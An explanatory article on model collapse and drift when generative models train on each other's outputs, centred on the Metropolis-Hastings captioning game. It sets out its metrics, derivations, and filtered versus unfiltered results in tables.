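# Training AI models on each other's outputs: drift, collapse and safeguards when two models take turns as teacher

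## How models come to learn from each other, and what can go wrong

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images or other data by training on examples, which can come from another model. That model may be a stronger teacher whose abilities developers want to pass to a weaker student, or a peer of roughly equal ability. Two peers can also take turns, each training on what the other has just produced. This might let models that were trained differently combine what they have learned without anyone sharing the original training data, but it is risky because neither model has a reliable way to separate the other's correct outputs from its mistakes.

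Much of this learning is unplanned. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed published accounts of how developers build large language models. They found that developers train on heavily overlapping collections of web text and add fresh web text at each update. Since that text now includes the output of many models, a new model trains on output from other developers' models as well as from its own predecessors. The accounts become vague after 2023, so the detailed evidence comes from older models.

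Other loops are deliberate. *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game* (Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues, 2025) paired two vision-language models, neural networks that connect images with text, to write one-sentence descriptions of pictures. One had been trained on COCO, a collection of images with detailed human descriptions of the objects in them, and the other on CC3M, a collection of web images with the looser text that accompanied them online. Given an illustration of a honeybee, the CC3M model described a honeybee, while the COCO model described a white bird.

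In the first turn, the CC3M model is the speaker and captions a set of images. The COCO model is the listener and is fine-tuned on those captions, which means its training continues on a smaller set of new examples. The models then swap roles, and the fine-tuned COCO model writes captions to train the CC3M model. These two turns make one round. If the listener trains on every caption it receives, the loop is an unfiltered alternation. An acceptance test is a rule the listener uses to keep or reject each caption before training on it. Without one, the listener trains on "white bird" and "honeybee" alike.

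A speaker writes captions by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same image can therefore get different captions, and the listener trains only on the ones the speaker produced, not on the others it could have produced.

### Collapse, drift, forgetting and homogenisation

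Concern about repeated training on generated data spread after *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) reported that it does lasting damage to models. The journal version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), includes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. Each cycle of producing data and training on it is called a generation. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers distinguished early collapse, in which rare material disappears, from late collapse, in which the output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less.

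Model collapse, broadly, is a growing loss of quality or diversity over repeated training on generated data. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and counted eight definitions. Under some, collapse means that error on real data rises, rises catastrophically or rises without limit. Under others, it means that rare examples disappear, variety declines, or models produce material that the original data would never have contained. The same result can therefore count as collapse under one definition but not another. One team trained successive image generators on synthetic data, saw the error double by the fifth generation and then level off, and reported a collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), who reserved the word for error that grows without bound, took the same result in *Is Model Collapse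 Inevitable?* as evidence that the models had avoided collapse.

Drift is any steady movement of a model's outputs away from the original data, whether or not quality falls. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives two small examples that show how drift differs from a loss of diversity. In the first, a model learns only the centre of a bell curve whose width is fixed at 1. Each generation estimates the centre from n draws from the previous generation's curve, which adds a new random error with variance 1/n. After T generations, the expected squared distance from the true centre is T/n, so the curve drifts without narrowing. In the second, the centre is fixed and each generation re-estimates the width. The curve then stays in place but almost certainly narrows towards a spike. Drift and loss of diversity can happen together in a captioning model, and a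 single error score will not distinguish them.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge caused by training on new data. It can happen in a single turn, even when the new data is flawless. For example, a captioner trained only on cars for long enough may get worse at birds. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines the word much more broadly, as any change in a model's predictions that comes from training on self-generated data. That definition makes degradation inevitable, but it also removes the distinction between forgetting and drift. The narrower sense is more useful for a pair of captioners, because one can measure it by testing each model on the kind of images it first learned from.

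Homogenisation, the last of the four, means that different models become alike in their outputs or abilities, so testing one model alone cannot reveal it. It can happen even as models improve. Vu and colleagues found that other models' outputs can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, while making the models' performance on shared tasks more similar.

### What happens to the old data

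Experiments on repeated training differ most in what happens to earlier data. Under the replace regime, only the first model trains on the original data, and each later model trains only on the output of the one before it. Under accumulate, the original data and every later batch stay in the training set. Accumulate-subsample also keeps all the data, but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size so that the compute needed for training does not grow. If every generation adds as many examples as the original set held, the original examples make up a tenth of the stored data after nine generations.

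Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the first two regimes with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, very small by current standards, trained on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data came from models. Error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when model output replaced the original stories, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to them. Because accumulation also gives later models more training data, the researchers ran a control in which the purely synthetic set grew at the same pace. Quality still fell, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories helped, not just having more data.

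Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added accumulate-subsample and compared all three regimes in five settings, from bell curves to language models. The error under accumulate-subsample was between those of the other two regimes and usually levelled off. For a bell curve under plain accumulation, they proved that the variance, averaged over many runs, approaches a fixed limit, which is about 98% of its original value with 100 samples per generation. Under replace, the fitted variance in any single run shrinks towards zero with probability 1. These papers share several authors, but other theoretical work agrees on the main point. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that under accumulation the error eventually rises towards a finite limit. There is less theory on accumulate-subsample. In a simulation in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model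 Collapse* (2024), its error seemed to flatten out above the level for accumulation, though it might still have been rising slowly.

A model can also lose details while its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved the major differences between faces, but glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated pictures.

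A captioning pair fits these regimes imperfectly. A listener that trains only on its partner's newest captions gets its data as in the replace regime, but its parameters still carry the effects of earlier training, whereas each generation in the story experiments started from a blank model. The results for such chains are therefore only a guide to what a pair may do. Experimenters can also use replay, training a model again on stored examples from its earlier training, or keep one model frozen, so that it supplies data or judgements while its parameters stay fixed.

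### How researchers measure the effects

BLEU and METEOR, two common scores for captions, measure overlap with captions people wrote for the same image. BLEU is based on the share of a caption's word sequences, typically up to four words long, that also occur in the human versions. It runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. METEOR matches single words, accepts shared stems and synonyms, and gives more weight to covering the human caption than to avoiding extra words. A correct caption can score lower on both because its phrasing differs from the human captions. A model that drifts towards its partner's style will therefore lose points on its own dataset even if it still recognises everything in the picture.

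CLIP-Score, introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021), needs no human captions. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes the score as the cosine similarity of the image's and the caption's vectors, multiplied by 2.5. This removes the dependence on wording but makes the score depend on another model, including any blind spots CLIP has.

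For language models, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Shumailov and colleagues measured later models' perplexity on real text, where a low value is a sign of quality. They also measured the original model's perplexity on later models' output, where a very low value can be a sign that the output has shrunk to the most predictable phrases.

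FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, is a similar measure for generated images, introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image-recognition network converts real and generated images into vectors, and FID measures the distance between the two sets of vectors by comparing their centres and spreads. A lower score is better, but a rise in FID doesn't show whether the generated images have shifted as a group or become less varied.

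A cruder measure of text diversity is the original Distinct score, which *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) defines as the number of different tokens divided by the total number. The same ratio works for four-word sequences, where a low ratio means that a model keeps reusing stock phrases. Longer texts contain more repetition anyway, so fair comparisons need equal amounts of text.

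### How sampling alone can remove a word

Suppose the word "small" appears in 20% of model A's captions. Model B reads 100 of them, counts how many contain the word, and from then on uses it in exactly that share of its own captions. Then A does the same with 100 of B's captions. Nothing else affects how often the word appears, since the models use no images, keep no record of earlier frequencies, and have no bias for or against the word.

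The speaker uses the word with frequency p, and the listener learns from n captions and ends up using it with frequency q. On average q equals p, so no handover tends to make the word more or less common. But q varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. At the first handover the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so B's frequency will typically be between 16% and 24%.

A handy measure of the remaining variety is p(1 − p). Twice this number is the chance that, of two captions picked at random, one contains the word and the other does not. Because the expected value of q² is the square of its mean plus its variance,

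E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

Each handover therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 here. The variety starts at 0.16 and is expected to halve after about 69 handovers, since 0.99 to the power 69 is about one half.

The word's frequency can settle only at zero or one. If none of the 100 captions in a sample contain the word, the listener never uses it again, and if all of them do, the listener uses it in every caption from then on. One of these eventually happens. Because the expected frequency stays at 20%, the word ends up in every caption with probability 0.2 and in none with probability 0.8. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) simulated this process with the same numbers in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, and all 25 of their runs ended at zero or one.

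Switching roles does not prevent this drift. When A becomes the listener again, it takes its new frequency from B's captions, and A's original 20% survives only through the sample that B drew. A to B to A is a single chain of copies, so the arithmetic is the same as if one model were copying itself. The outcome depends on whether anything enters the chain from outside. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another's output and remain stable as long as that other model draws only on stable sources. A closed pair has no such sources. Mixing in original captions at every handover would keep pulling the frequency back towards 20%. Learners with prior biases, which iterated learning theory studies, would steer the frequency in a direction that chance alone would not.

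How fast variety shrinks depends on n, the number of captions per handover. With 15,000 captions, the number of images in one of Matsui and colleagues' experiments, the expected variety falls by only 0.4% over 30 rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues argue on similar grounds that, at the scale of the web, total collapse through sampling would take trillions of models. But a rare word that appears in only one of the n captions has about a 37% chance of disappearing at the next handover, however large n is.

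So if two captioning models change a great deal within a few dozen rounds, the chance loss of common words is unlikely to be the cause. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error, which were deliberately left out of the example: a network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training procedure may miss the best fit even when one exists. Two real models also start with different vocabularies and different sets of mistakes.

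## Two captioning models fine-tuned on each other's captions without a filter

Matsui and colleagues designed their captioning game around an acceptance test. As a baseline, they also ran it without the test, so each listener trained on every caption its partner proposed. This baseline shows fairly directly what unfiltered training on a peer's output does to two captioners that can already describe pictures.

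The two models had learned to describe pictures differently. COCO pairs its human descriptions with labels for 80 kinds of object. The web alt-text in CC3M can be abstract or mention things not visible in the picture. For a photograph of a fruit market, the CC3M model wrote "the fruits are in season", while the COCO model described a group of people standing around the market. *キャプション生成ゲームを通じた複数の視覚言語モデルのベイズ的統合* (松井, 山木 and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese paper by the same team, gives this example and several details that the English version leaves out.

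Each model has an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector, a text decoder that writes a caption from that vector, and a text encoder that turns captions into vectors so that the model can judge how well they fit the picture. The researchers froze the image encoders and trained only the text parts, to study language separately from vision. Any change in the captions therefore comes from how a model puts a picture into words, not from how it processes the picture.

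The pair captioned 15,000 images from COCO and CC3M that neither model had seen in pretraining. The researchers set the game to 30 rounds, with ten passes over the new captions at each update. They fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They chose rank 8, at which the correction to a 768-by-768 weight matrix has about 12,000 adjustable numbers instead of 590,000. They used LoRA partly because they hoped it would limit forgetting.

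### Replay was almost certainly on

Their other guard against forgetting was DER++, a replay method. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues developed it in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) for image classifiers that learn tasks one after another. DER++ keeps a buffer of earlier training examples, each stored with the correct answer and the model's logits, the raw scores the model gave every possible answer at the time. Logits hold more information than the answer alone. For instance, they can show that a classifier gave "3" a fairly high score when shown a handwritten 2.

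For the text decoder, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) has three terms:

L = −log q(c | z) + α‖h′ − h(z′)‖² − β log q(c″ | z″)

In the first term, z is the vector of a new image and c is the caption the listener has accepted for it. The term is small when the listener gives that caption a high probability. The other two terms use images from the buffer. The α term compares the stored logits h′ with the model's current logits h(z′), so it penalises changes to the model's old responses. The β term is small when the model still gives a high probability to c″, the image's caption in the original data. Training averages each term over many examples.

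Each model's buffer held 5,000 examples from its own pretraining data, and the researchers set α and β to 0.05. Buzzega and colleagues had found that 0.5 for both works stably and that the exact values matter little. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), which includes DER++ as a baseline, also uses 0.5. The replay was weak by that standard, but the comparison is rough because the size of each term before weighting depends on the model and the task. The two caption terms are easier to compare, and an original caption counted for a twentieth as much as a new one from the partner.

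Matsui and colleagues don't explicitly say that replay was on in the unfiltered version. But they define that version as the same game with the acceptance probability fixed at 1, ran the filtered game with the same parameter settings, and list the DER++ weights under "common settings". So the forgetting described below very probably happened even though both models kept rehearsing some original data. The researchers didn't run the pair without replay, so we don't know how much replay helped.

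### The models largely exchange styles

The researchers tested both models on held-out images from each dataset. The table gives BLEU@4 (the usual four-word version of BLEU) and METEOR multiplied by 100, and CLIP-Score on its original scale. Each cell gives the score after pretraining, then the score after unfiltered fine-tuning.

| Test images | Model | BLEU@4 | METEOR | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
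| COCO | CC3M model | 6.32 → 26.52 | 12.93 → 24.39 | 0.747 → 0.772 |
| COCO | COCO model | 31.61 → 9.59 | 27.37 → 15.00 | 0.808 → 0.747 |
| CC3M | CC3M model | 7.42 → 1.64 | 11.14 → 7.16 | 0.765 → 0.717 |
| CC3M | COCO model | 1.30 → 4.19 | 6.61 → 8.22 | 0.720 → 0.705 |

On COCO images, the two models nearly swap BLEU@4 scores. The CC3M model's score rises by 80% of the initial gap between them, and the COCO model's score falls by 87% of it. On CC3M images, the CC3M model's score drops almost to where the COCO model's began, while the COCO model's score rises by just under half of the initial gap.

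The captions changed in the same way. For the fruit market image, the CC3M model now described a man and woman shopping at a stall, which is much closer to COCO's style. For the honeybee illustration, the COCO model had described a white bird but now wrote "vector illustration of a honeybee". Matsui and colleagues note that "honeybee" does not occur in the COCO model's pretraining captions, so the model most likely learned the word from the CC3M model. Unfiltered training can evidently pass on correct information as well as style.

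CLIP-Score moves in the same direction as BLEU@4 in three of the four rows. The exception is the COCO model on CC3M images, where BLEU@4 triples but CLIP-Score falls slightly. PAC-Score, which also compares captions directly with images, falls too, from 0.575 to 0.563. This can happen because BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches CC3M's alt-text, so a stock opening such as "vector illustration of" can raise the score whenever the original caption starts the same way. Alt-text is often not a plain description of the image, so a model can get closer to its wording while describing the image less well.

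The improvement on COCO images also looks smaller by CLIP-Score. The CC3M model closed 80% of the gap in BLEU@4 but only about 40% of the gap in CLIP-Score, so it matched COCO's phrasing more closely than it matched the COCO model's accuracy.

Judging by CLIP-Score, the two models seem to have become worse overall, not just exchanged styles. A pure exchange would have reversed their strengths but left the pair as good as before. Instead, their average score fell from about 0.74 to 0.71 on CC3M images and from 0.78 to 0.76 on COCO images. On CC3M images, both models finished below 0.720, the weaker model's starting score. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smallest of these differences could be noise.

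### The frisbee that became a baseball bat

COCO and CC3M differ so much that a lower BLEU score could reflect lost knowledge or just different phrasing. Matsui and colleagues' second experiment separates these causes better, because both models learned from COCO and differed only in which objects they had learned to name.

The researchers divided COCO's object categories between two subsets, COCO-a and COCO-b. Both included "person", the most general category, and every other category went to only one of them. An image entered a subset only if all its labelled objects belonged there. The researchers pretrained one model on each subset, then had both models caption 15,000 of the leftover images. These images contained objects from both subsets, so each model repeatedly encountered objects that only the other had learned to name.

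The researchers scored the captions by searching them for phrases close in meaning to each category name. For each category, precision is the share of mentions that are correct, and recall is the share of images containing the object that have captions mentioning it. They averaged each measure over all categories and combined the averages, P and R, into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

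One test photograph shows men with frisbees on a field. Frisbees were among the COCO-a categories, and the COCO-a model originally named them correctly, while the COCO-b model wrote about baseball. After unfiltered fine-tuning, the COCO-a model wrote "two men are holding up their baseball bats in the grass", and the COCO-b model described a man holding a frisbee.

Small gains in the average scores hide this almost completely. F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.384 for the COCO-a model and from 0.354 to 0.387 for the COCO-b model, compared with 0.530 for a model pretrained on all of COCO. The scores for individual categories show that each model became better at naming its partner's objects and worse at naming its own. Phrasing is a poor explanation for the loss, which counts as forgetting in the narrow sense, because the two models had learned the same style of caption.

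In another baseline, the researchers trained each model on its pretrained partner using knowledge distillation. The model learns from the probabilities its partner gives to every possible next token, not just from the tokens the partner happened to draw. F1 was 0.355 for the COCO-a model and 0.358 for the COCO-b model, and the individual categories showed similar gains and losses. So a model can forget about frisbees by imitating a partner that has never learned about them, even without sampling error.

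### One exchange or thirty rounds?

The swap is puzzling if the models took strict turns, because they should then come to agree whichever goes first. If the COCO-a model is the first speaker, the COCO-b model learns "frisbee" from it and produces "frisbee" when it becomes the speaker. If the COCO-b model is the first speaker, both should end up with baseball bats.

The same reasoning applies to a whole style of captioning. Let D be the gap between the two styles, and suppose the listener moves a fraction λ of the way towards the speaker each turn. After one turn the gap is (1 − λ)D, and after two it is (1 − λ)²D. The gap shrinks every turn and never changes sign, so the models can come to share a style but can't swap styles.

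In the English paper's pseudocode, both models instead propose captions before either one trains, so one round changes the gap to (1 − 2λ)D. This is negative if λ is above one half, so a single round can swap the styles, but the next round would swap them back. After 30 rounds the two models would be nearly alike or, if λ was very close to 1, would have moved back toward their original styles.

Real networks won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the outcome does look more like the result of one large exchange than of a long series. Matsui and colleagues compared the captions that the two models gave to the same images. BLEU@4 between them rose only from 3.03 to 7.36 after unfiltered training, compared with 33.93 when the acceptance test was on. The researchers describe the baseline as fine-tuning on captions that the two pretrained models generated for each other, which could also mean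 a single exchange. But they write that they fine-tuned the models alternately, and they plot the unfiltered pair over many rounds, so it isn't clear whether the models had one exchange or many. The results are therefore stronger evidence about what a peer's unfiltered captions do to a model than about what 30 rounds of alternation do.

### Forgetting or collapse

Neither version of the study measures diversity. The English paper has no appendix, and the appendix to the Japanese one compares the two models but does not count distinct words or captions. BLEU does not measure diversity either, since a change of style can lower the score even if the captions are as varied as before.

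Whether this counts as model collapse depends on the definition. The COCO model's fall from 31.61 to 9.59 would qualify if collapse means any rise in error on the original data, but the question is open if it means a loss of variety. There is also little sign of a loss that keeps growing from round to round. The one quantity the researchers tracked over time, a likelihood that measures how well a caption fits both models' image vectors, dropped near the beginning for the COCO model, to about the CC3M model's level. Matsui and colleagues write of forgetting and over-adaptation to the partner's captions, which fits the evidence better than collapse.

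A later experiment did count distinct outputs. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) ran a version of the game in which the text parts of both models started from random weights, so the pair had to invent a language. Each message was five tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100, which allows ten billion different messages. The models took strict turns, and each listener trained before it became the speaker.

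When the listeners accepted every proposal for 40 rounds, the models ended up with an average of 3.5 different messages for 5,000 test images. In another run, which the researchers left out of the averages, the unfiltered pair ended up repeating a single token in every position. The two models' messages were usually well aligned with each other, as expected with strict turn-taking, but contained little information about the images. Models using their partner's message to pick the right image out of ten succeeded 15.8% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

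Accepting everything caused this severe lack of variety. But these models started without a language and had no original captions to replay, so the result is better evidence of how a shared language fails to form than of how an existing one decays. Pretrained captioners start with a large vocabulary and many phrasings learned from humans, which might slow or prevent this narrowing. Testing this would require little more than counting the distinct captions after each round of the original game.

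## An acceptance test that lets the listener reject captions

Without a filter, the COCO-a model picked up "baseball bats" from a partner that had never learned to name a frisbee. In the full captioning game, the listener can refuse such a caption. It checks whether the speaker's caption fits its own image vector better than the caption it currently holds for the same image. It always accepts a caption that fits better, and it accepts some that fit worse, with a probability set by a statistical method called Metropolis-Hastings sampling.

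### The game step by step

For each image, Matsui and colleagues have the models go through these steps:

1. Perception: each model turns the image into a vector with its own image encoder.
2. Proposal: the speaker samples a caption from its text decoder.
3. Judgement: the listener calculates how well the new caption and its current caption each fit its own image vector, then accepts or rejects the new one.
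4. Learning: the listener trains on whichever caption it now holds.
5. Swap: the models exchange roles.

When the listener rejects a caption, the image stays in training with the listener's own current caption instead. A filtered model therefore learns partly from its partner's captions and partly from its own.

To judge a caption, the listener needs a number for how well it fits an image vector. A text encoder normally turns a caption into a single vector. Matsui and colleagues add an adapter called ProbVLM, which turns a caption c into a bell-shaped probability distribution over image vectors. The height of this distribution at the listener's own vector z is the likelihood, p(z | c). For a photograph of a frisbee game, a caption about frisbees should have a higher likelihood than one about bats, provided the encoder associates both words with the right pictures.

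### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling can draw captions at random so that each caption c appears with a target probability π(c), using only the ratios between these probabilities. For example, we may know that one caption should be three times as common as another, but not how common either should be, because calculating that would require adding up a score for every possible caption.

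The method always has a current caption c. It draws a candidate c* from a proposal distribution q, which can be almost anything, and calculates

R = π(c*) q(c) / [π(c) q(c*)].

It moves to c* with probability R, or with certainty if R is above 1. Otherwise it stays at c and counts c again. The π terms favour captions that should be common. The q terms correct for the proposer's bias by lowering the chance of accepting captions that are proposed too often.

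To see why this gives the right frequencies, suppose the captions already occur with probabilities π. The share of steps that go from c to a different caption c* is π(c) q(c*) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of π(c) q(c*) and π(c*) q(c). Swapping c and c* doesn't change it, so steps from c to c* are as common as steps from c* to c, and the captions continue to occur with probabilities π.

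A chain that starts elsewhere also approaches these frequencies under mild conditions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which applies the method to language models, names two: the chain must be able to reach every possible output, and it must not get stuck in a regular cycle. But this is guaranteed only in the long run, and after a single step the frequencies can still be far from the target.

### Why the test needs only the listener's likelihood

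In the captioning game, the target is the distribution of captions that are plausible given both models' image vectors. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | z_A, z_B) ∝ p(c) p(z_A | c) p(z_B | c),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The prior p(c) is the probability of the caption before anyone has seen the image, so it is high for ordinary English and low for gibberish. The formula assumes that the two vectors are independent once the caption is known.

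The speaker's own posterior, meaning its distribution over captions after seeing the image, is p(c | z_speaker) ∝ p(c) p(z_speaker | c). These are two of the three factors in the target, which is therefore proportional to p(c | z_speaker) p(z_listener | c). Putting this into the Metropolis-Hastings ratio gives

R = [p(c* | z_speaker) p(z_listener | c*) q(c)] / [p(c | z_speaker) p(z_listener | c) q(c*)].

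The proposals come from the speaker's decoder. If the decoder samples from the speaker's posterior, then q(c) equals p(c | z_speaker), and likewise for c*. Everything to do with the speaker cancels, leaving

R = p(z_listener | c*) / p(z_listener | c).

The listener can calculate this without access to the speaker's vector, weights or training data. Suppose the log-likelihood is −14 for the new caption and −12 for the current one. The ratio is e⁻², so the listener accepts the new caption with probability 0.135. If the two values were reversed, it would always accept.

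The prior has cancelled as well. Matsui and colleagues never specify p(c), because neither training nor captioning uses it.

### Frisbee, bat or ball

To see how the test affects the training data, suppose a photograph of a frisbee has only three possible captions, all equally likely under the prior. The speaker favours "bat", but the listener's likelihoods favour "frisbee".

| Caption | Speaker's probability | Listener's likelihood | Product | Share in the target |
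|---|---|---|---|---|
| frisbee | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 58% |
| bat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 25% |
| ball | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 17% |

Without the acceptance test, the listener trains on "frisbee" 20% of the time. The test raises this to 58% in the long run, even though the speaker still proposes "bat" 60% of the time.

If the listener holds "bat", it will accept either alternative, since both fit better. After one proposal, the probability that it holds "frisbee" is 20%, the same as without a filter. The filter helps on later proposals, because a listener that holds "frisbee" accepts "bat" only one time in seven. The probability of "frisbee" rises to 33% after two proposals and 51% after five.

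In the pseudocode of Matsui and colleagues, the listener keeps its caption from turn to turn, so the test can run up to 30 times on each image. In the later game by Ochiai and colleagues, the listener writes a fresh caption for every comparison and makes only one decision. If it drew that caption with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it would end up with "frisbee" 66% of the time, closer to its own probabilities than to the joint target. Ochiai and colleagues accordingly describe their test as an approximate rule and do not claim exact sampling.

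### Results with and without the filter

Matsui and colleagues ran the filtered game on the COCO and CC3M captioners with the same settings as the unfiltered baseline. The table shows how much each score changed from its value after pretraining, with BLEU@4 multiplied by 100.

| Test images | Model | BLEU@4, unfiltered | BLEU@4, filtered | CLIP-Score, unfiltered | CLIP-Score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
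| COCO | CC3M model | +20.20 | +11.18 | +0.025 | +0.036 |
| COCO | COCO model | −22.02 | −10.84 | −0.061 | −0.020 |
| CC3M | CC3M model | −5.78 | −3.92 | −0.048 | +0.003 |
| CC3M | COCO model | +2.89 | +1.00 | −0.015 | +0.015 |

With the filter, the COCO model finished with a BLEU@4 of 20.77 on its own dataset, compared with 9.59 without it, so the filter roughly halved the drop in its score. The CC3M model finished at 3.50 instead of 1.64. Even with the filter, the COCO model lost about a third of its original score and the CC3M model about half.

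The filter lowered BLEU@4 on the partner's dataset, from 26.52 to 17.50 for the CC3M model and from 4.19 to 2.30 for the COCO model. This is unsurprising if the listener rejects some of its partner's captions, because BLEU is higher when a model's phrasing matches the partner's.

CLIP-Score, which ignores phrasing, was higher with the filter in all four rows. Averaged over the two models, it rose by a little under 0.01 on both sets of images with the filter, but fell on both without it. The pair therefore seems to have improved slightly, although the COCO model still described COCO images less well than before the game. For the honeybee illustration, it now wrote "vector illustration of a honeybee with the name and address", which also mentions the text in the picture.

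There are two reasons for caution besides the lack of repeated runs. First, ProbVLM was designed for models such as CLIP, so the acceptance test may favour the same captions that score well on CLIP-Score, though this is an inference from how the two work and nobody has tested it. Second, if the unfiltered pair had only one exchange, not 30 rounds, the comparison mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of playing more rounds.

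Matsui and colleagues also report that the joint likelihood of the captions, given both models' image vectors, rose during the filtered game. The acceptance test favours captions with a high likelihood, so this mainly confirms that the test works as designed.

### Other ways of combining two models

The experiment with divided COCO categories is better evidence because it counts correctly named objects instead of relying on CLIP-Score. It also compares the game with other ways of combining two models. Weight averaging takes the mean of the models' parameters. An ensemble runs both models and averages their raw scores for each next token, while PackLLM uses an average weighted by the models' perplexity. The table repeats the scores for distillation and unfiltered captions for comparison.

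Where the table has two values, they are for the COCO-a and COCO-b models. Time is how long it takes to write a caption, relative to a single model.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| Distillation | 0.564 / 0.547 | 0.259 / 0.267 | 0.355 / 0.358 | 1.00 |
| PackLLM | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.377 | 2.00 |
| Unfiltered captions | 0.601 / 0.581 | 0.282 / 0.290 | 0.384 / 0.387 | 1.00 |
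| Ensemble | 0.663 | 0.295 | 0.408 | 1.85 |
| Filtered captions | 0.670 / 0.645 | 0.345 / 0.338 | 0.455 / 0.444 | 1.00 |
| One model trained on all of COCO | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.530 | 1.00 |

The filtered models closed about half the gap between their starting scores and the score of the model trained on all of COCO. Their precision was close to the ensemble's, and most of their advantage came from higher recall, meaning they mentioned more of the objects that were there. Both named the frisbees correctly. They mostly retained their original categories but slightly forgot some, such as tennis rackets.

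Weight averaging failed almost completely. The averaged model described the frisbee players as playing ping pong in front of a car. Averaging can work when two models are variants of the same trained network, but these two had learned separately, so the same parameter might not have the same function in both.

The times in the table cover only caption writing. They leave out the 30 rounds of captioning and fine-tuning that the filtered pair went through first, whereas an ensemble needs no further training. The game therefore saves time overall only if the models go on to write enough captions.

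The COCO-b model could recognise a good caption about frisbees without having learned to write one, probably because its text encoder had already learned the word. If the encoders under ProbVLM came from CLIP or a similar network, they had learned from far more pictures than COCO-b contains. The test would then partly pass the encoder's earlier learning to the decoder, and it would probably work less well for a listener that had never been trained on the word. Both points are inferences, since the experiment did not separate what the encoders had learned from what the decoders had learned.

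### From naming games to captions

The acceptance test comes from research on how a shared vocabulary can arise between individuals who cannot observe each other's internal states. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) gave two models views of the same objects from different angles, and each model assigned every object one of ten arbitrary signs. The models started with no shared vocabulary and received no reward for agreeing.

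With only ten signs, the speaker can calculate its posterior exactly and sample from it, so the cancellation in the acceptance ratio is also exact. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the whole game, including the learning steps, is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler for the two models' joint posterior. Swapping roles lets both models learn, but they point out that the proof doesn't require it, since one-way communication would sample from the same distribution.

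The adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, measured how well the signs matched the true categories. On photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, the filtered models scored 0.76 and 0.77. Models that accepted everything scored 0.52 and 0.50, which was worse than the 0.64 and 0.65 of models that never communicated. A central procedure with access to both models' internal states scored 0.74, so keeping those states private did not lower the filtered models' scores.

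The advantage was smaller on handwritten digits. Both models that used the filter scored 0.78, while those that accepted everything scored 0.68 and 0.65. In both experiments, the models also agreed with each other more when they used the filter.

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, found a weaker effect when they paired a computer with a person. The final analysis covered 69 participants, who sorted pictures of notched circles into up to three categories. They saw the pictures in grey, and the computer received only colour values, so each had information the other lacked. The computer's labels scored 0.609 on the adjusted Rand index when it used the acceptance test and 0.469 when it accepted every proposal, but the difference was not statistically significant.

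This only partly tests what happens when both sides accept everything, because the participants could reject the computer's labels in every condition. Their decisions also tracked the acceptance probability in the formula, so people seem to apply something like the acceptance test without being told to.

*Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) uses the same rule in a simulation of two agents that develop shared symbols for emotions. It defines the target directly as the product of the two agents' distributions over symbols, and the listener can again decide whether to accept a symbol using only its own information.

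### Rejecting captions at random does not work

A filter might reduce forgetting simply because the listener trains on fewer of its partner's captions. Ruling this out requires a control in which the listener rejects the same number of captions at random. Matsui and colleagues did not include one, but Ochiai and colleagues did in their game with invented messages. The table shows how often a model used its partner's message to pick the right image out of ten.

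| Acceptance rule | Correct image chosen |
|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings test | 62.0% |
| Score from the listener's image-text matching classifier | 38.3% |
| Accept everything | 15.8% |
| Accept at random, at a similar rate | 10.0% |
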